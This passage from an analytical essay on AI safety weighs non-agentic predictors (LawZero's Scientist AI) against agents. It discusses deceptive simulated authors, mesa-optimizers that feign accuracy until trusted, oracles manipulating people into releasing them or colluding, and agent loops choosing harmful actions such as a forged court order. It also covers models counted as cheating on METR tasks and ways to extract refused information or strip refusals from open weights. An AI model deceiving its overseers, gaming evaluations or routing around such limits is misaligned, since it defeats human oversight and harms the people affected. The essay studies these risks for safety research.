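| A strong research paper | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| A paper beyond nearly everybody | 10% | 0.01% | 99% |

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would most likely have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. They also had a GPT-3.5 model write a short article about the future of AI. The model ended the article by attributing it to "an AI writer". This is only suggestive, because OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

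Predicting what an AI author would write is a problem only if that AI might be misaligned. A model asked for a complete solution to AI alignment could treat a deceptive superintelligence trying to manipulate its readers as the most likely author, and then write its best guess at what that superintelligence would say. This would be a problem even if the model weren't superintelligent itself, just as it would be a bad idea to take advice from a human expert doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

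Users could describe a world with fewer AIs. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or in which AI safety researchers survive a nuclear war and keep working for decades. But a superintelligence could fake the evidence for such a world. Suppose the model puts a probability of 1 in 1,000 on a hidden AI that can and would do this. If the user's scenario had a 1 in 100 chance of arising naturally, the probability that a hidden AI faked it is about 9%, but this rises to about 91% if the scenario had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The scenarios most useful for getting advanced research out of a model tend to be improbable.

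Developers could also train only on older text, which lowers the probability of a hidden AI but wastes recent data. Or they could remove everything written by AIs and hope the model learns never to predict an AI, although a superintelligence could get people to write on its behalf. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting might safely produce anything that a group of highly capable people could do in perhaps five years, but nothing beyond that, so their method also needs a limit on how much people ask of the model.

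Much of the difficulty arises because an ordinary predictor predicts only observations. If it predicts what a security camera will show, its prediction is the same whether the camera is filming a diamond in a vault or a picture of one that a thief has placed in front of the lens. A user can tell a language model that a respected journal praised a proof, but not that the proof is correct.

Bengio and colleagues want to make "the proof is correct" a separate statement with its own probability. A user would ask Scientist AI whether a particular alignment method works, rather than ask it to continue a paper that solves alignment. The chance that a deceptive AI had proposed the method would count against it. This answers the problem of imitated authors well, provided that the Predictor learns the difference between a statement being true and someone having written it, even in subjects where it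 has seen few established facts.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep enough information for somebody to recover ordinary next-word prediction from it, so a user who wanted a simulated agent could still get one. People also want proofs, programs and plans as well as probabilities. Another component has to write these, and the Predictor then has to judge them even though that component may be trying to deceive it.

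### Characters inside language models

Researchers have looked for such characters inside real models by studying emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on flawed code or bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Several of the features that changed seemed to represent misaligned characters. One, which the researchers call a toxic persona, most strongly controlled the misbehaviour and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the models' alignment.

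Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four models with downloadable weights and investigated where the characters came from. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Artificially strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned the models' behavior nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

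The evidence so far fits a simple account in which a model learns about villains from human stories and narrow training makes it act like one. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on the stories themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did, including in other models. This is encouraging for LawZero because it suggests that a model can read about a villain without adopting the role, and that the danger comes from examples that present the villain's words as the assistant's own answers. Contextualized data would contain only reports of what somebody said. This support is indirect because nobody in these experiments trained a model on such data.

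Other results suggest that a misaligned model isn't simply playing a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of eight toxic characters, and compared the answers with those of models trained on insecure code. The toxic characters put little value on care and fairness, though some gave loyalty, authority or purity the highest possible score. None of the eight reproduced the misaligned models' pattern of answers. The paper interprets this as a collapse of the assistant character rather than its replacement by a toxic one.

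Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. A developer therefore can't find out what kind of character a model is reproducing just by asking it.

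These studies measured answers to separate questions, and none followed a character through a long plan. They are good evidence that language models contain something like characters, which training can strengthen or damage, but not that any of these characters pursues a goal persistently enough to count as a dangerous agent.

### A goal that training did not ask for

Unlike a simulated agent, which disappears when the prompt changes, an agent built into the network would remain. Researchers call this an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. It searches for ways to achieve a goal, which can differ from what the training was meant to achieve.

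The argument that training a network to predict could produce a goal-directed agent starts from limited computing power. A network can't work out everything about the world before it guesses the next word, so it will predict better if it selects which parts of the problem to work on. Hubinger and colleagues expect every competent predictor to contain some planning machinery to make this choice. The machinery is harmless as long as it only allocates computation, but it becomes dangerous if it also serves an aim in the outside world, such as keeping the network in use.

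A network with such an aim, and enough understanding of its situation, would have a reason to predict accurately throughout training, because its developers would alter it if it predicted badly. It could start to mislead people once they relied on it. Its training record could be identical to an honest predictor's, just as the CoinRun agent's record was identical to that of an agent whose goal was the coin.

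There are reasons to think goal-directed agents are unlikely to appear inside predictive models. Hubinger and colleagues consider prediction the easiest objective they know of to instil, because it is so simple. Ordinary language-model training also scores each prediction separately, on text that already exists. The model's outputs don't affect which text it sees next, so it gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy now for influence later. A goal about the outside world would also use capacity that could have improved its predictions. But training doesn't directly penalise such a goal either, and these reasons apply much less to a model that developers later train with reinforcement learning.

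Separating claims from facts does little against an inner optimizer, which could give false answers about facts as easily as about claims. Rewarding true answers has a related weakness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the system believes. It proves that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and in a position to guess correctly will be truthful whenever it is honest. But developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, so a system could be truthful about everything they check and dishonest about the rest. Some of the most important questions for a guardrail fall outside what developers can check, because they concern harms nobody has observed yet.

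Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen, and rely mainly on their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. As further protection, the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which rules out schemes that depend on remembering earlier answers. Developers can also start the network with all its probabilities near 50%, so that it is far from confidently rating any action as safe. Researchers could also choose a harmless set of Predictors to stand in for the dangerous ones, and test whether the signals that guide training also happen to identify members of that set. If they do, training might be favouring dangerous Predictors by accident.

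The lack of memory is a weaker protection than it sounds because the same network answers every question. A fixed tendency to excuse one kind of harm would affect every answer about that harm, even without memory.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a system with no hidden aims could learn to steer events if its developers reward it for accuracy after people have acted on its forecasts. In the earlier bank example, announcing a probability *q* of failure makes the true probability *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so only a forecast of 0.5 stays correct.

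Suppose developers count failure as 1 and survival as 0, and penalise the forecaster by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome. If the forecast had no effect on the bank, the forecaster would do best by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When the forecast does affect the bank, the average penalty is:

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

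The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, which the forecaster can now influence.

| Forecast | True chance of failure | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast gets the worst score. Training on this penalty would favour a forecaster that says the bank is certain to fail or certain to survive, because either announcement makes the bank's future easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same incentive on a larger scale. They point out that dead people are easier to predict than living people, and that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones.

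If people refused to act on forecasts that lead somewhere terrible, this would favour predictable futures that merely look good, and people are not very good at judging complicated futures. Refusing can also be against each person's interests. A shareholder who hears that a stock will fall does better to sell, even though everybody would be better off if nobody sold.

An oracle's advice can also change which answer people should want. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a hypothetical oracle whose advice lets an apparent defender sabotage an attacker. This reverses the two sides' roles, so it is no longer clear which of them the oracle should help.

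Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to reward an oracle for accuracy without rewarding it for influence. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about reward, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody will read its answers.

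After the oracle answers a question, a random process decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally, an "erasure" occurs and nobody reads it. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would bring it no reward, because it is rewarded only when its answer can't influence anybody. Its best strategy is therefore to report what it would expect to happen if nobody read the answer.

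Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the incentive with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before the public saw it, the company made its ordinary profit, which ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw the prediction, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would ordinarily have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones. For that company, a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

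Wrong answers in the published cases are a drawback of making the oracle safe, but for some questions people want those answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes people will act on the answer and make it false. A counterfactual oracle would predict what will happen if nobody is warned. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in an imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

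The method works only for questions whose answers can be scored automatically. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer has been erased. The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. For questions that don't suit this design, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This limits the oracle's influence but doesn't remove it. An oracle that may only name a stock that will rise could still make the stock rise by naming it. Two such oracles could also collude, each supplying half of a harmful message.

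A language model's training includes no erasures, so Hubinger and colleagues considered describing a world in which a random number generator has told people to ignore the model's output. They were pessimistic about this because other predictors in that world might still forecast what the model would have said, and people might act on those forecasts. They thought it more promising to describe a world without powerful AIs, but this brings back the problem of improbable scenarios.

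LawZero's separation of claims from facts doesn't help with self-fulfilling forecasts. "The bank will fail" is a statement of fact, and announcing it makes it more likely to be true. LawZero relies instead on never rewarding influence, and on releasing a forecast that will remain correct once people hear it. Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if the forecast is 50% or lower, but only a 10% chance if the forecast is higher, because drivers stay away. Every forecast is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would have the software release a forecast whose error is about as small as possible.

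Influence can also build up between training runs. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a language model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Training then reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation, because it now predicts the text better, although nobody intended to reward influence. LawZero's rule doesn't fully prevent this, because it lets later runs learn from the results of earlier forecasts. Labelling the source of each claim should keep a popular explanation from passing for a fact, but if a forecast caused a bank to fail, the failure would enter the next training data as a fact.

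### Agents in the universal prior

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised the possibility that goal-directed agents could appear inside a predictor even without human writing or faulty rewards. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, a theoretical starting point for a predictor that knows nothing about the world. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.

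As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument, some short programs will simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, shows how much complexity can come from a short description. Beings with preferences might evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that part of their own universe serves as the output of one of the programs. They could then make that output match a predictor's data perfectly until a crucial moment, and change it to get the decision they want.

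This works only if a program that describes their universe, and where in it to read the output, is not much longer than a direct description of the predictor's data. Nobody knows whether that is true. Sceptics also ask why beings with enough computing power to study other universes would want anything from this one.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* raises the more practical objection that no real machine can consider every program, so any predictor people build will be an approximation, to which the argument may not apply. The commenter also expects the argument to fail once somebody tries to state it formally. The objection about approximation seems to me the best reason not to worry about present models, since a neural network couldn't simulate a universe for long enough for anybody to evolve in it.

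In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the author takes the argument more seriously than before. The ideal predictor in the argument does not account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Manipulators might be able to exploit that mistake, although the author still has many reservations.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that a more general argument can replace the part of the worry that relies on a universal prior. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version that could apply to ordinary predictive models. A model might infer that its data come from a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation could change what happens next. A future AI could even run many such simulations to influence the model's predictions. Careful prompts can't rule this out, because a simulation could reproduce anything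 in a prompt.

A model may never develop the idea, since having it doesn't improve predictions during training. But a model that searches very generally for explanations of its data would find it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical understanding of how people collected its data, and they think developers would probably need to inspect a model's internal workings to be confident it was such a predictor.

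Scientist AI is closer to the ideal predictor than a language model is, because it gives some weight to every theory that can be written down and favours short ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can consider a theory about a malicious agent without becoming such an agent. If that theory came to outweigh the others, people could discover it by asking the system to explain its data. The theory would also predict that the agent will do harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

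This works for a malicious agent whose harmful acts the theory predicts, but less well for Christiano's manipulators, who control what their theory predicts and would make it predict that a harmful action is safe. The error would be a false statement of fact, so separating facts from claims would not expose it. The bound on dangerous Predictors would not help either, because it concerns Predictors that depart from the ideal answer, and here the ideal answer itself would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the ideal answer as a separate condition, which developers must check or assume for each kind of harm and each use of the system.

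## How easily does a non-agentic model become an agent?

Even if a developer avoids all of these problems and trains a general predictor with no aims of its own, somebody can still turn it into an agent on purpose. If the model can estimate how likely an outcome is after each possible action, a few lines of ordinary code can select and carry out the action most likely to produce the outcome that person wants.

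### A loop around a predictor

The code needs a goal *G*, a description *s* of the situation so far, and a list of possible actions. It asks the model for the probability of *G* after each action, carries out the action with the highest estimate, adds the result to *s*, and starts again:

next action = argmax*ₐ* P(*G* | *s*, *a*)

Here "argmax" means the action *a* that makes the probability largest.

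Imagine that the owner of a small printing firm connects such a loop to the firm's email and tells it to get a late invoice paid by Friday. The model makes these estimates:

| Action | Customer pays by Friday | Customer pays and orders again | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a polite reminder | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Offer a 5% discount | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Send a forged court order | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

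The loop sends the forged court order. If the owner changes the goal to getting paid and keeping the customer, the same loop offers the discount. The model's estimates are the same in both cases, and all of them may be accurate.

The goal is in the loop, so nobody would find it by examining the model. The model fails Fornasiere and colleagues' test for having a goal, which is a preference between outcomes, but the model and loop together pass it. So even if it is true that the model is safe because it has no goals, the firm's customers learn very little from that. LawZero's rules restrict how developers train a Predictor, but they can't restrict what code somebody attaches to it later. The owner could add a one-line guardrail that rejects any action with more than a 0.01 chance of serious harm, and the loop would then offer the discount under either goal, but whoever runs the code can delete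 that line.

A goal written in code has an advantage over one that forms inside a network because people can read and change it. They may still write it badly, as the owner did.

The loop also needs a more accurate model than an ordinary user does. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 10% chance of working, and the model badly overrates about one action in a thousand. A person who asks about a single action will almost never get a bad estimate, but a loop that compares all 1,000 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one overrated action, and it will then choose an overrated one.

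Such a simple agent has other limits. It needs estimates of what an action causes, but a model trained on records may instead estimate what usually accompanies that action. For example, creditors mostly send solicitors' letters to their worst payers, so payment seldom follows a letter in the records, even if the letters help. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with the length of the task. Three possible actions at each of ten steps produce 59,049 sequences to compare, so a useful agent needs a model that can generate a few good plans.

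### Veedrac's paperclips

A capable enough model might supply the loop itself. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagines a language model that predicts text extremely well but keeps no memories between answers and can do only about ten seconds of human thought at a time. Its developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

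The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed. Or one copy of the model might have responded to the lack of coordination among copies by writing code to give later copies better information. Other copies might have added error handling, a shared database and access to more computers, until the best-organised branch shut down the rest.

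Training made the model in the story good at answering questions, and an agent is a good answer to the question of how to get a lot of paperclips. The model doesn't need a hidden wish to become an agent. Veedrac therefore argues that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that agents are the most accessible way for good answers to do damage. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could recommend calling a different model.

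One reader called this more of a story than an argument. The reader also thought Yudkowsky's claim that a single line of code separates an oracle from an agent was true only "in the limit", because real agents have to keep thinking while they act. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one step at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is still different from carrying it out. The reply seems right, since the invoice loop works this way too. The reader's doubt about realistic systems is harder to dismiss, because a swarm of programs can organise itself only if the underlying model writes code that nearly always works and detects when it doesn't.

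Another comment pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is highly optimised but harmless. Veedrac answered that it is harmless because the domain is so limited. That answer supports the case for narrow systems, although Veedrac wasn't arguing for them. If dangerous answers become reachable because a domain is broad, then removing the agency from a general model leaves much of the danger, and narrowing the model removes more of it. *Agents are dangerous* makes a related point about agents that use general-purpose search: only their model of the world limits what they can optimise. A loop around a protein predictor could design proteins but couldn't do unrelated tasks, such as collecting an invoice.

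### From scaffolds to trained agents

Another comment on the essay predicted that somebody would build a tool that ran a model's code at the press of a button. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists built many such scaffolds around GPT-4. The best known, Auto-GPT, had the model break a goal into steps, carried out each step with tools such as web search, and put the results into the next prompt. These early agents rarely finished anything complicated. They repeated themselves, lost track of the goal or missed their own mistakes. A better scaffold could only partly make up for skills the model lacked.

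Developers now train models to act as agents. They give a model tools and a task, let it act for many steps, and apply reinforcement learning to the results. The model learns to plan, test its work and recover from errors, much as o3 learned to check its own contest programs. This training makes the model a better agent, but it also moves some of the goal-directedness from the loop into the network, where nobody can simply read it. As with the CoinRun agent, the model may have learned a goal its developers didn't intend.

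The best public record for judging how much reinforcement learning adds beyond a scaffold comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models in the same scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 models, so the improvement from one model to the next must come mostly from the models. Reinforcement learning can't account for all of that improvement, because the models also became larger and were trained on better data.

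The timing of progress gives a rough idea of how much agent training contributed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the length of task agents could complete had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time fell to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, while companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump but concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* later put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. According to the post, growth should slow again once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable part of spending on computation. Both estimates fit the view that agent training sped up an existing trend. Isolating its effect would require running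 the same pretrained model in the same scaffold with and without the training.

Even a trained model depends on writing things down and reading them again. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. These questions differ from METR's tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model limited to a single burst of thought, like the one in Veedrac's story, is far weaker than the same model in a loop.

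### The length of task an agent can complete

The more useful agents become, the harder it is to persuade anyone to settle for a predictor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If people need a time *t* for a task, and the agent's horizon is *h*, the curve has the form:

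P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, an agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes a task's difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. The measure is relevant to agency because success on such a task depends on a long series of decisions that build on one another.

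In 2025, o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

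The range is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. By May 2026 it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The June result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable the measurements had become. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts METR classified as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

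METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe the same gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

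The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

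Horizons on real work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved at METR's pace of a doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

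### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests work closer to what customers buy. It gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

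An increase of this size can make it worthwhile for a customer to try an agent first. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and an employee's time to judge the result costs $60. If the agent fails, the customer hires the freelancer. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first costs $665 on average, more than going straight to the freelancer. At 41.3%, it costs about $432. At these prices, the agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than about 13% of the time, so the incentive to use one would have appeared during that year.

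Defenders of tool AI could object that the index should compare an agent with a professional who has an excellent non-agentic model, not with a professional alone. METR's horizon doesn't include that comparison either. Both measure how much agents can do, which sets an upper limit on what a customer loses by refusing to use them. The loss could be small for a project in which a person asks a model twenty questions and assembles the answers, and large for one that takes thousands of small steps.

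### Keeping a predictor from becoming an agent

To prevent the conversion, a developer can keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own computers and answer questions only through an interface. Every loop then has to send its questions to the developer, which can limit or ban automated use. The developer can easily recognise a crude loop, which sends a few hundred questions that share a goal and differ only in the proposed action. A scaffold that asks for one next step at a time is harder to recognise because its questions resemble an ordinary conversation. These controls don't stop the developer itself, which has the model and probably the strongest commercial reason to build an agent from it.

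If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can privately run the model in an agent loop. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the model as an agent, which is probably the greater danger, because scaffolds achieved little in 2023 without such training.

Requiring a person to approve each step keeps the system from acting alone. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps for a task that would take a professional 12 hours. At 30 seconds a step, approval takes 100 minutes, which still saves most of the professional's time, although competition gives firms a reason to skip it, as Gwern argued. The quality of the approval is a bigger worry. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the whole record of each one. Even so, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the suspicious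 behaviour. An employee who sees one command at a time has much less information. Veedrac's developer could refuse because the program was a few lines long and its purpose was plain.

The approval step is part of the scaffold. A company can require it in products it runs itself, but a user who has the weights can write a scaffold without it.

A developer could instead build a model that refuses certain questions, particularly about what would happen if somebody took a given action. Unfortunately, other questions can reveal the same information. By Bayes' rule:

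P(*G* | *a*) = P(*a* | *G*) × P(*G*) / P(*a*)

P(*G*) is the same for every action, so a loop can rank actions by P(*a* | *G*) / P(*a*), using only questions about the past. Suppose firms send reminders in 70% of late-payment cases and offer discounts in the other 30%. Among the cases in which the customer paid, the model estimates that 56% involved a reminder and 44% a discount. Dividing gives 0.8 for reminders and about 1.5 for discounts, so the loop offers the discount without ever asking what a discount would do. (The trick fails if firms chose discounts for their easiest customers, for the same reason that the records make solicitors' letters look useless.)

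A model that refused such questions also couldn't work as a guardrail, because a guardrail relies on the same kind of question as the invoice loop, with "harm" in place of "payment". A guardrail limited to a fixed list of harms would be much harder to turn into a general agent, though a malicious user could still use it to search for the action with the highest estimate of harm.

Refusals are particularly easy to remove when a model's weights are open. A model that refuses a question still contains the knowledge needed to answer it, so a user could probably retrain it to answer more easily than they could restore a subject that developers had filtered out of its training data. Limits on a model's knowledge last longer. A user with the weights of a protein predictor could build a loop that designs proteins, including harmful ones, but would need a different model to build a general agent.

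## Would limiting generality weaken an AI's grasp of human values?

A protein predictor has no concept of harm, so it can't recognize a harmful use when someone builds a loop around it. Critics of caps on generality think the problem is wider, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for a cheaper supplier doesn't want one that uses forced labour, but rarely thinks to say so. To fill in what a request leaves out, a system has to know a lot about people, and language models get that knowledge from the same broad training that makes them general. A developer who narrows a system to make it safer may therefore end up with one that follows instructions literally and does damage nobody thought to forbid.

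### Knowing, caring and needing

This objection conflates three separate things: knowing what people value, being motivated by it, and needing that knowledge or motivation for the task. A con artist knows exactly what his victims value and uses it against them. A well-meaning house guest who throws out a jar of sourdough starter has the motivation but not the knowledge. A chess program lacks both, but doesn't need them to play chess.

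Limiting an AI's generality mostly removes knowledge. How much that matters depends on whether the task requires that knowledge, and on whether an AI that knows what people value is easier to motivate by those values.

### The argument over GPT-4

Language models learned a great deal about human values without anyone trying to teach them. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about alignment.

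Barnett pointed to stories that Yudkowsky and Soares had used to explain why alignment is hard. In one of Yudkowsky's, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares borrowed another from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4 seldom makes mistakes like these. It generally does what its users mean, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

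Barnett acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to know human values. But it might lie or stay silent, so people couldn't use what it knew. With GPT-4, a developer can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett argued that a later model of this kind could serve as the explicit "human value function" that MIRI's researchers had expected to be hard to specify. Getting an AI to care about that function would remain a separate problem.

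Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the genie story was about how much detail a wish contains, all of which has to get into an AI's preferences as well as its predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need them, though a lack of good bearings isn't why nobody has built one.

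A commenter summarised Barnett as claiming that a very short piece of code can now point at human values, since it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A sceptic answered that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks more slowly than the AI calling, whereas a language model built into a system could share everything the system knows about its situation.

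I think much depends on how the answers are used. If a person consults them before acting, average human judgement is mostly good enough. Small errors matter far more if a program searches thousands of outcomes for the one that scores highest, because the search tends to pick outcomes that were scored too high, just as the invoice loop tended to pick actions its model had overrated. In the same discussion, Soares made the related point that he wasn't impressed that a model would recommend calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. For him, the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when something optimises for them very strongly, and answers to everyday dilemmas don't identify those concepts.

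A defender of the broom story added that its point was that even a small goal can lack a natural stopping point, not that the broom misunderstands the word "fill". A broom that is 99% sure the cauldron is full can become 99.9% sure by adding another bucket, and its goal gives it no reason to keep the floor dry. Another commenter replied that developers already train AI systems to do limited jobs without such disasters, so a theory that implies they can't must be wrong somewhere. That is a fair point about current systems, but MIRI's worry is about systems whose plans people can no longer check.

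If Barnett is right, limiting an AI's breadth has a major drawback, because a strictly narrow system would lack the knowledge of human values that broad training provides with almost no extra effort. On Yudkowsky's view, the limit sacrifices much less, because a lack of such knowledge was never the main obstacle to alignment.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge went further than Barnett. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argued that the premise behind the sharp left turn is probably backwards. By "alignment" he mostly means the ability to judge outcomes, and he gives five reasons to think this is easier than bringing outcomes about:

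- Developers who train language models on human preferences use a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. It is often just a small component on top of a large general model, and it works well without much effort.
- A judge that is uncertain can assume the worst and usually do fine. A system that has to act under uncertainty needs to get the details right.
- Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and many results in computer science have this form.
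- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it. Few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

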